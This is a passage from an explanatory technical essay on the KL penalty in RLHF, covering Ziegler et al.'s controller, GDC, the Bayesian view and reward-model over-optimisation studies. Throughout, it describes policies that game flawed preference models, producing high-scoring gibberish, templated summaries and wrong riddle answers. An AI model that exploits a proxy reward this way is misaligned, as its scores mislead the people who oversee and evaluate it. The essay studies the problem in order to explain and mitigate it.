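R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the extract and y is the continuation.

- r(x, y) is the preference model's score.
- π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the original model give to this continuation of this extract.
- The logarithm of their ratio is the gap between the two log-probabilities. It is positive if training has made the continuation more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Averaged over the policy's own output, it equals the KL divergence, which cannot be negative.
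- β is the number of reward points that each nat costs.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of the released code, illustrates the calculation with the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would". The code applies the penalty to each token and adds the preference score, here 0.4, at the last one. The figures below show the calculation after one training update, with β at its starting value of 0.15.

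| Token | Log-probability, original model | Log-probability, policy | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | −3.321 | −3.653 | −0.332 | +0.050 |
| "he" | −4.998 | −5.041 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| "would" | −3.869 | −3.234 | +0.635 | −0.095 + 0.4 = +0.305 |

The rewards add up to 0.361, so the drift has reduced the total by 0.039 points. (The blog post leaves out the minus sign in front of the penalty, but the formula requires it.) Two tokens receive a small bonus because the policy has made them less probable.

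The penalty here is tiny because one update had barely changed the policy. It becomes very large for a policy that almost always produces the same string of gibberish. Suppose the string has 24 tokens and the original model would give each a probability of one in ten thousand. The gap in log-probability is then about 221 nats, so at β = 0.15 the penalty is about 33 points. The gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty scored only about 8 points on their sentiment classifier.

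"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, because a policy that concentrates its probability on a few continuations moves away from the original model, which spreads probability more widely. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the preference model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it is part of the task definition, because the team relied on the penalty rather than the labellers to keep the text coherent and on topic.

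The labelling instructions support this. The researchers told labellers to consider the characters' moods, or the quantity and vividness of physical detail, but the instructions don't mention grammar or whether a continuation fits the extract. Labellers also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled, which may have introduced some preference for sensible text. The penalty encourages a continuation to stay on topic because ρ(y|x) depends on the extract. A fluent sentence about a spaceship has a low probability under ρ after a scene in a police station, so a policy that often produced it there would incur a larger penalty.

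### There was no separate "Coherence Coach"

A popular retelling, a video script posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called Writer, describes a "Values Coach" that learns from human ratings and a "Coherence Coach" that favours realistic text. The script states that the Coherence Coach is the original GPT-2, which is the frozen model. Readers could easily mistake it for another trained judge, like the classifiers that Wu and Hu or Cho and colleagues had built to recognise sentences that belong together.

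The frozen model supplied only the probability of each token, which it had learned by predicting ordinary writing. In the style tasks, this model was GPT-2 with further training on books. Ziegler and colleagues did not train a separate model to judge coherence, or collect labels of coherent and incoherent text to train one.

The penalty on a text depends on the policy's own probability of producing it as well as the original model's. An ordinary sentence incurs no penalty while the policy produces it as often as the original model would, but it does once the policy produces it more often. The comparison to a coach is therefore also slightly misleading, because a coach would presumably give the same text the same mark every time.

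### A rule about full stops

Part of the readability came from a hand-written rule. The policy always wrote 24 tokens, so its text could stop mid-sentence. The team wanted labellers to see complete text, so it showed them only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each one off at that full stop. During training, a continuation without a full stop in that range received a fixed score of −1, whatever its style.

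The preference model could hardly have learned this rule from the labels, because labellers never saw a continuation that broke it. The KL penalty would not have enforced it either, because the original model often wrote sentences that ran past the limit, and the policy could do the same without drifting from it. A similar rule in the summarisation tasks gave a score of −1 to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

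The team calls the full stop "a crude approximation" for the end of a sentence. It was easy to check for, and it addressed a specific fault that neither the preference score nor the penalty covered.

### How the controller adjusted β

A fixed β did not produce a predictable amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore set a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β:

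error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 and β is 0.15. The error is 0.5, which is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the divergence were 5.4 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1% to 0.1485. Raising β strengthens the penalty on drift and pulls the policy back, while lowering it lets the policy move further.

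The KL targets were 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token, so a typical token in the policy's output is about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the original model. This leaves little room for collapse. A policy that always continued an extract in the same way could stay within 10 nats on that extract only if the original model had at least a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing those exact 24 tokens, and few passages of fiction are that predictable.

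However, the controller reacts slowly, so the policy's divergence can exceed the target. Because β can rise by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes 35 updates. Hugging Face had trouble keeping the divergence near its target when reproducing the style tasks, because two software libraries implement the same optimiser slightly differently and one version made larger adjustments early in training. With a larger GPT-2 and a target of 6 nats, the divergence reached 17.5 in one run, which the team took as a sign of over-optimisation.

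For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.1, a drift of 10 nats lowers the reward by one point, or one standard deviation of the original model's scores. At 0.03, the same drift lowers it by 0.3 points. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that later practice also moved to a small fixed β, or in many recipes for reasoning models to no KL penalty. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still includes a version of the controller.

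### Results on the style tasks

For each of 1,024 extracts, three labellers compared the models' continuations, and the majority decided which model had done better. The table shows how often labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices, which were made among continuations from the original model.

| Compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 88% | 86% |
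| A model trained on the Amazon-review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| A model trained on 20,000 human choices | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 choices collected during training | 50% | 48% |

Five thousand choices were enough, and 20,000 gave little or no further improvement. The comparison with the Amazon-review classifier suggests that a sentiment score learned from product reviews is a poor substitute for asking people which story continuation sounds happy.

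These percentages measure style rather than coherence. The labellers followed the same instructions as in training, and they did not compare the model with one trained without a penalty. They also often disagreed. On sentiment, two labellers picked the same option out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 62% for two of the researchers.

The printed samples are the main evidence that the text stayed coherent. In one extract, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The sentiment model continues with a constable who "smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them", which is grammatical and fits the scene. Other samples are a little worse, such as "He's a good heart man", but none resembles the strings of repeated adverbs that appeared without a penalty.

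The sentiment model's samples are also rather alike. The paper prints nine of its continuations, three for each of three extracts, and seven mention a smile or someone smiling, while none of the original model's nine do. Readers would probably not object to any one of these sentences, but the policy clearly relied on mentions of smiling to make text sound happy, and a KL target of 10 nats allowed this repetition.

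### More distance, more reward

Ziegler and colleagues measured the trade-off with a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using the Amazon-review classifier as the reward. They trained policies to different KL divergences from the original model and plotted the reward each one earned. Policies that moved further from the original model earned more reward, but the team reports that the generated text became less natural.

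The plot of reward against distance shows that a stricter limit on distance reduces the reward the policy can earn. It does not measure naturalness, and it cannot show over-optimisation because the same classifier provided both the training reward and the measure of success. A developer cannot tell from the score alone when extra reward stops being worth pursuing.

The reward depended on the length of training as well as on how far a policy had moved from the original model. For smaller divergences, the team could estimate the highest reward possible at a given distance. After two million episodes, the number used in the main experiments, the policies were still well below the estimate for their distance, and longer training closed most of the gap.

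### Labelling the policy's own output

The KL penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text the preference model was trained on. Online data collection, the team's term for collecting fresh labels on the policy's own output, instead extends that training data to cover the text the policy now produces.

The team collected these labels faster early in a run, and by the halfway point it had three-quarters of those it planned to add. It retrained the preference model 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far.

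Fresh labels made no clear difference to sentiment or descriptiveness, as the table of style results shows. The team suggests that these tasks may need very little data. The low KL targets may also have reduced the need for fresh labels, since a policy that stays close to the original model produces text much like the samples already labelled.

For summaries, however, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh labels 65% of the time on news articles and 64% on Reddit posts, with 60,000 training labels in each case. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The average ROUGE score on news was 28.7 with fresh labels and 25.6 without, although the team warns that the gap could be largely noise because results varied between runs. On Reddit posts the two scores were almost equal.

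OpenAI reports that labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes of the model generating a sample, which left little time to check them. By the time the system identified a poor labeller, some of that person's choices might already have been used to train the preference model. The team blames this setup for its failure to notice that labellers were favouring copied sentences. In future, it planned to label a batch of samples, train the policy against a fixed preference model, then label the new policy's output and repeat.

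## How does a penalty for leaving the original model differ from a reward for fluency?

A fluency reward and a KL penalty both favour text to which a frozen language model assigns high probability. The only difference is that the KL penalty also rewards the policy's entropy. The best policy under a KL penalty therefore keeps much of the original model's variety, whereas the best policy under a fluency reward produces the same text every time. Both objectives still allow gibberish if it gets enough extra reward to offset its low probability under the frozen model.

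### Splitting the penalty in two

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL divergence splits into two sums:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log π(y) − Σ π(y) log ρ(y)

The first sum is the policy's entropy with the sign reversed. The second is the average log-probability that the original model gives to the policy's texts, written E[log ρ(y)] below. Multiplying by −β gives the penalty as it enters the reward:

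−β KL(π, ρ) = β E[log ρ(y)] + β H(π)

The KL penalty is a fluency reward plus an entropy bonus, both with weight β. This is exact only when the original model scores fluency. Some fluency rewards used a different scorer, such as a language model tuned on news.

The earlier example, with one sensible and one garbled continuation, shows how the terms combine.

| Policy's probabilities (sensible / garbled) | Average log ρ | Entropy | Sum (minus the KL divergence) |
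|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 (unchanged) | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.693 | −0.511 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | −2.083 | 0.325 | −1.758 |

The fluency term is highest for the policy that always writes the sensible continuation, entropy is highest for the even split, and their sum is highest for the unchanged model. A KL penalty alone therefore leaves the model as it was, whereas a fluency reward alone narrows its output to the most probable text, which in practice is often generic or repetitive.

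The entropy bonus that failed to stop gibberish in the sentiment experiments is also a special case of the KL penalty. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the penalty would reduce to an entropy bonus if the original model gave every text the same probability. The fluency term would then be a constant, so it could not distinguish language from gibberish.

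### The best policy under each objective

With a fluency reward alone, training maximises the policy's average of

r(y) + β log ρ(y)

With a fluency reward, each text's total reward is fixed, whatever the policy does. The average reward is therefore highest when the policy always writes the text with the highest total. If several texts tie for the highest total, any mix of them is equally good.

The KL penalty adds −β log π(y) to each text's value, so a text becomes worth less as the policy writes it more often. Ziegler and colleagues stated the resulting best policy without deriving it, and Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors supplied a proof. It starts by defining a candidate:

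π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) + β log ρ(y) = β log π\*(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

average reward − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The policy cannot change β log Z. The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

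The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds. For any two texts A and B,

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = ρ(A) / ρ(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The penalty preserves variety by keeping the relative odds of two texts with equal rewards the same as under the original model. If one text's reward is higher by β, the weight on the penalty, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.72. Reward can't raise the probability of a text from exactly zero, but this gives little protection because language models normally give every string of tokens a nonzero probability.

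### Ordinary text, pleasant text and gibberish

Suppose only three texts are possible. The original model writes ordinary text with probability 0.9 and pleasant text with probability 0.1. It writes gibberish one time in a billion, too rarely to noticeably change the other two probabilities. The preference model scores the ordinary text 0, the pleasant text 2 and the gibberish 10, so it badly overrates the gibberish.

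At β = 0.5, the fluency-only totals are −0.05 for ordinary text, 0.85 for pleasant text and −0.36 for gibberish, so the best fluency-only policy always writes the pleasant text. For the KL penalty, the values of ρ exp(r/β) are 0.9, 5.46 and 0.485. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| β | Fluency reward alone: always writes | KL penalty: ordinary | KL penalty: pleasant | KL penalty: gibberish |
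|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary text | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | pleasant text | 13.1% | 79.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.25 | gibberish | almost 0% | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

The fluency-only policy always picks the text that the KL policy writes most often, because both objectives rank individual texts by r + β log ρ. But the KL policy also writes other texts, which the fluency-only policy never does. At β = 1, the fluency-only policy never writes pleasant text, which people prefer, but the KL policy writes it almost half the time. At β = 0.5, the fluency-only policy has the advantage of never writing gibberish, which the KL policy writes about one time in fourteen.

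The KL policy settles at these proportions because a text becomes less valuable as the policy produces it more often. At β = 0.5, including the entropy part raises the pleasant text's total from 0.85 to 0.96, and raises the gibberish's total from −0.36 to the same 0.96 because gibberish is rare. Ordinary text also ends at 0.96, so shifting probability between the three gains nothing.

In both cases, gibberish overtakes pleasant text when β falls below about 0.43. Gibberish scores 8 points more but is 18.4 nats less probable under the original model, so the extra reward equals the extra penalty at β = 8 / 18.4. Halving β halves the lead that gibberish needs, from 9.2 points at β = 0.5 to 4.6 at β = 0.25. Preference scores have no upper limit, and if their errors are heavy-tailed (the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows), some text may earn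 more reward than it loses to the penalty at any β.

Real gibberish comes in many versions, which makes the fluency-only objective stricter against it than the KL penalty. Suppose that instead of one garbled string with a probability of one in a billion, there are a thousand with a probability of one in a trillion each, and that each scores 10. The KL policy gives them the same combined share as it gave the single string, because that share depends on their total probability. The fluency-only policy compares single texts, so at β = 0.35 it would still choose pleasant text, while the KL policy would write gibberish almost 99% of the time. Adding up probabilities also helps sensible text under the KL penalty, since sensible text also comes in many versions that are each improbable.

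Training aims at these policies but may stop well short of them. If a string has a one-in-a-billion probability at the start, a policy that samples two million texts will probably never produce it unless training first shifts the policy towards more probable texts that already score well and lead to it. The fluency term alone can also do better in practice than the theory suggests, as it did in the melody experiments. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, remark that when a reward-maximising policy does not settle on one output, this is a side effect of the network's limited capacity.

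### The original model as a prior

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief using evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) base their argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* on this similarity. The original model is the prior, which gives the probability of each text before the update. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior, or updated distribution.

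Their example uses a reward r equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so at β = 1, exp(r) is that probability. Suppose the original model gives a polite reply with probability 0.6 and a rude one with probability 0.4, and the chances of these being inoffensive are 100% and 5%. Multiplying each reply's probability by its chance of being inoffensive gives 0.6 and 0.02, so the posterior probability of the polite reply is 0.6/0.62, or 96.8%. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the original model and keeping each reply with a probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive.

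Lowering β to 0.5 squares the evidence, as if a second, independent judge had reached the same verdict. The rude reply falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the polite reply rises to 99.8%. On this reading, a small β treats one preference model's score as if many judges had agreed on it.

The proof requires rewards of zero or less, so that exp(r) can be a probability. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this requirement without changing π\*.

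The Bayesian reading explains a collapse that flawed scoring cannot. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a policy trained on reward alone would eventually produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A model that can produce only one sentence is undesirable, however good the sentence. They concede that users may need only one best answer per input for a task such as translation, but argue that even then a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

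They also claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Reward maximisation without a KL term leads to degeneration, while some methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence work well, so they attribute the success to minimising the divergence. However, the two descriptions are exactly equivalent, so they lead to the same policy at the same β. Describing training as divergence minimisation does make it easier to locate a failure, because either the target distribution is bad or training has failed to reach a good one.

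The gibberish at β = 0.25 comes from the target itself. A score of 10 then counts as evidence that multiplies the prior by e⁴⁰, which overwhelms a prior of one in a billion. Bayes' rule does not correct for false evidence, and a better training algorithm would only bring the policy closer to gibberish. In the same paper, Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

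### Choosing the target distribution first

If training amounts to approaching a target distribution, a developer can choose that distribution directly. Khalifa et al. do this with a two-stage method called Generation with Distributional Control (GDC).

The developer states requirements as averages over everything the model writes, such as "all texts are about sport" or "half of them mention a woman". GDC then finds the distribution that meets these requirements while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. When every text must pass a yes-or-no test, this distribution is the original model restricted to texts that pass, with their relative odds unchanged. Texts that fail have zero probability, whereas the KL-penalised policy always gives them some probability. GDC's target can therefore exclude gibberish, but only if the developer has a test for it.

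Second, training moves the policy towards that target. The system samples texts and raises the log-probability of each one by an amount proportional to

target probability / probability of sampling it

A text that the policy already samples too often gets a small weight, so training does less to make it more likely, whereas an ordinary reward stays the same however often the text appears. In GDC++, Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors added a correction that makes the weight negative whenever the policy gives a text more probability than the target does.

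The two approaches also measure distance in opposite directions. KL-penalised training minimises KL(π, π\*), an average over the policy's own texts. A policy that wrote only a subset of texts making up 1% of the target, in the right proportions, would be 4.6 nats away on this measure, and at β = 0.1 it would lose less than half a point of reward compared with the best policy. GDC penalises lost variety far more heavily because it minimises the divergence averaged over the target's texts, which is infinite if the policy never writes something that the target includes.

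### What happened to fluency and diversity

Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with three alternatives on 17 tasks, using GPT-2. In one task, a classifier had to judge the text "very positive". They drew 10,000 samples from each trained policy:

- Training on the classifier's verdict alone produced phrases such as "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality".
- One alternative rewarded each text that passed with its probability under the original model. This is close to a pure fluency objective, since the best policy always writes the most probable positive text. All 10,000 samples were "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"
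- With a KL penalty, that sentence appeared 4,418 times, and another piece of newspaper boilerplate appeared 3,560 times.
- The GDC samples printed in the paper each appeared once.

The second policy's output is fluent but useless, as theory predicts. The KL result is more surprising, because all positive texts earn the same reward in this task, so the best KL-penalised policy would produce them in the same relative proportions as the original model. GPT-2 is very unlikely to have used those two sentences for most of its positive text. Training probably failed to reach the target distribution.

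In later experiments, Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors took more measurements, including Distinct-1 and Self-BLEU-5. A higher Distinct-1 is better because it reflects less repetition of words within a text. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much wording a policy's texts share, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | Texts that pass | KL from original, in nats | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
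| Positive sentiment | Original model | 17% | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| | Reward only | 100% | 80.07 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| | KL penalty | 98% | 5.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| | GDC++ | 60% | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | Reward only | 100% | 117.24 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| | KL penalty | 68% | 6.03 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | GDC++ | 77% | 7.53 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The KL penalty prevented almost all of the repetition within texts that reward-only training caused. On the sentiment task, GDC++ also kept more variety between texts, but far fewer of its texts were positive. On the "WikiLeaks" task, GDC++ satisfied the requirement more often, but it moved further from the original model and had no advantage in variety between texts.

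The sentiment comparison also puts the KL penalty at a disadvantage because of how the researchers set it. The original model already wrote positive text 17% of the time. Restricting it to that text would produce a KL divergence of log(1/0.17), or about 1.8 nats, and the optimal policy for this yes-or-no reward moves no further from the original model, whatever the value of β. But the researchers used an adaptive controller with a target of 6 nats, which would have kept lowering β to allow more drift than the task required. This may explain much of the lost variety.

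GDC also has difficulty reaching its target. To test whether this was specific to their method, Khalifa and colleagues collected 4,600 GPT-2 texts that contained the word "amazing" and trained GPT-2 on most of them with standard fine-tuning. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its outputs, and versions that used it more often had begun to memorise the training texts.

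There is less evidence on fluency itself. On positive text, GDC's output had a perplexity of 13.5 under a separate GPT-2. The figure was 29.3 for PPLM, which steers GPT-2 while it generates, and 26.8 for CTRL, a larger model controlled by codes, at its recommended settings. The comparison did not include the KL penalty, and the scorer had the same architecture as GDC's starting model, which probably favoured GDC. Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors list KL divergence under "Fluency" in their results, which assumes that closeness to GPT-2 means good prose.

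### What a low KL divergence does not measure

If the original model is poor at something, staying close to it preserves the weakness.

The KL penalty depends on how far a policy moves from the original model, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. In their Bayesian paper, Korbak and colleagues note that language models tend to reproduce the dishonesty, offensiveness and social bias of their training data. Suppose that the original model answers a question with a popular misconception 70% of the time and correctly 30% of the time. A policy that keeps those odds has a divergence of zero, while one that reverses them has a divergence of 0.34 nats. The divergence would also be 0.34 nats if the original model were right 70% of the time and the policy were wrong 70% of the time.

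Khalifa and colleagues found such a bias in a GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women only about 7% of the time. Raising that share to half would require a KL divergence of at least 0.65 nats from the tuned model, which a KL penalty would discourage. With their method, GDC, they could set the share as a requirement, and it rose to about 36%.

The penalty is similarly limited in keeping text relevant, because it does not discourage changes of subject that the original model often makes. One of GDC's samples of negative text begins "The chicken is so bad it's literally going to die" and moves on to a dog with a bad diet. GPT-2 changes subject like this without further training.

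Coherence across a long text is even harder to capture, because the penalty is a sum over individual tokens. A story might call a character Anna on the first page and Maria on the tenth. If the original model's predictions no longer reflect the earlier name, and it gives "Maria" half the probability of "Anna" at that point, the mistake lowers the text's log-probability by 0.7 nats, in a total that may run to thousands. A model that made better use of the first page would give "Maria" a much lower probability, so the penalty for the error would be larger. The experiments by Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors used texts of 40 tokens, which are too short to show whether a policy can keep a long story consistent.

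## How far does staying close to the original model limit over-optimisation?

A KL penalty limits over-optimisation, mainly by stopping the policy before it moves too far from the original model. In the most controlled experiment on this question, policies trained with a penalty did no better than unpenalised policies that had moved the same distance.

Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against distance from the original model, but without a second judge the plot could not show over-optimisation. Later studies added one. Lambert distinguishes this quantitative research, which compares training scores with real performance as optimisation continues, from looser observations that too much RLHF makes a model worse.

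### Summaries at growing distances

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They first trained each model to predict the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, and used this version as the original model in the KL penalty. Several of the researchers had worked on the GPT-2 project, but this time they had labellers work through large batches between training runs. On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

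The final models used β = 0.05 and did well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post on the study, reports that labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% when adjusted for length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later used openly available models to reproduce both the gains and their growth with model size.

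The team also tested how much optimisation a preference model could withstand. They trained policies with different values of β against an earlier version of their preference model, then asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. The preference model's scores also predict these choices. The average human-written summary scores zero, so people should prefer a summary that scores 2 to an average human-written one about 88% of the time.

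Under light optimisation, labellers liked the policies' summaries more than before. Under heavier optimisation, their approval fell well below what the preference model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their choices. OpenAI also reports that the best samples scored about as high as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. This suggests that the preference model remained useful up to the top of the range it had seen in human writing and failed somewhere beyond it.

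The paper lists the distances for three of the policies trained against this preference model:

| β | KL divergence from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving β increased the policy's distance from the original model fivefold, so a modest change in the coefficient can move a policy much further. The final models were trained against a later preference model at β = 0.05. The 1.3-billion-parameter model ended at 18 nats and the 6.7-billion-parameter model at 14 nats.

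An appendix shows summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from the original model had reached 250 nats. Over 48 tokens, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so the policy gives a typical token in its summaries about 180 times the probability that the original model does. One summary is of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with an abusive demand for change and the word "pls".

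All eight printed summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoght wise", whether the post is about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the gist of each post. The text is barely English and follows a template, but unlike the sentiment model's output, it has not collapsed onto a single string.

The same study measured how often the original model's log-probability, which is the fluency part of the KL penalty, was higher for the summary that labellers preferred. For pairs of summaries written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, that model's log-probability agreed with labellers 59% of the time. For pairs written by the models trained on human feedback, agreement fell to 50% or less, while the preference models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. A high probability under the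 original model may rule out gibberish, but it didn't help to choose between two summaries from a trained policy.

### Replacing the human judges

Human comparisons cost too much for a study with hundreds of measurements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large preference model stand in for people. Their procedure had four steps:

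1. They took a preference model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the gold reward.
2. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the team marked whichever response had the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for validation.
3. They trained proxy preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.
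4. They optimised responses against a proxy and measured what happened to the gold score.

For the last step they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It involves no training, but the selection still changes which texts come out, so it has a KL divergence from the original model:

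KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

A response that scores higher than a fraction u of the original model's outputs is selected only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1), and the logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among selected responses, log u averages −1/n if scores never tie, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.91 nats.

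Best-of-n sampling can make a given output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. If the original model writes a particular piece of gibberish once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 will produce it at most once in a million. A KL penalty gives a much weaker guarantee, because a high enough score can outweigh it. But Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling also over-optimises, so over-optimisation does not require text that the original model would almost never write.

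The paper illustrates this with a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy of 12 million parameters.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado, "a swirling cloud of swirling air" | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

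The correct answer is selected at n = 10, but readable wrong answers replace it at larger n. According to the paper, individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than averages do. In the last row, the gold scorer rates the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. This illustrates a weakness of the method that the paper acknowledges. The experiment measures the gap between two preference models, but not the further gap between the gold scorer and human judgement.

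### The rise and fall of the gold score

To describe the results, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence as their measure of distance, d. They set the original model's average score to zero and fitted a formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a governs the early gains, and b governs how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. Each method has its own values. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.)

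For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

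With these coefficients, the gold score would peak at about 148 samples per prompt, and using 60,000 would lose a third of that gain. Halving b to 0.125 would double the peak gold score and move the peak to 16 nats. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so over-optimisation would hardly matter in practice.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the decline after it is more gradual than for best-of-n sampling. Under the formulas, best-of-n sampling has lost its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning has lost its gain at about 7.4 times.

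The researchers found these formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted the data best, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula must be wrong very near the origin, because its slope there is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the original model. How far a policy can safely move therefore seems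 to depend mostly on the preference model.

The effect of a KL limit also depends on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement, and also to produce the same over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that PPO policies and best-of-n samples were of similar quality at the same average preference score, but that the PPO policies were further from the original model. A limit of 10 nats might therefore be strict for PPO and loose for best-of-n sampling.

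A general reason, according to Gao and colleagues, is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, such as switching between equally good phrasings. This increases its divergence from the original model without doing harm. They also note that a small but well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially while adding very little divergence.

### The penalty worked like early stopping

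Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they fixed the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and varied the penalty's weight.

The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original model. If a run without a penalty passes through 20 nats on its way to 100, and a run with a penalty settles at 20, this finding implies that both policies have the same gold score at 20 nats. The penalty only determined how far the policy finally moved, so a developer could have obtained the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the same distance.

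At a given distance from the original model, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

The best policy under a KL penalty is the one with the highest proxy reward at its distance from the original model, and the objective doesn't include the gold reward. A penalty can help the policy gain more proxy reward for the same divergence, but some of that extra reward may come from exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

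The paper distinguishes two kinds of mistake, and limiting distance helps only with the second. The first is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. A response whose proxy score is 2 points above average will then have a gold score only 1 point above average, on average. Noise of this kind halves the apparent gain at any distance from the original model, but it would never make the gold score fall.

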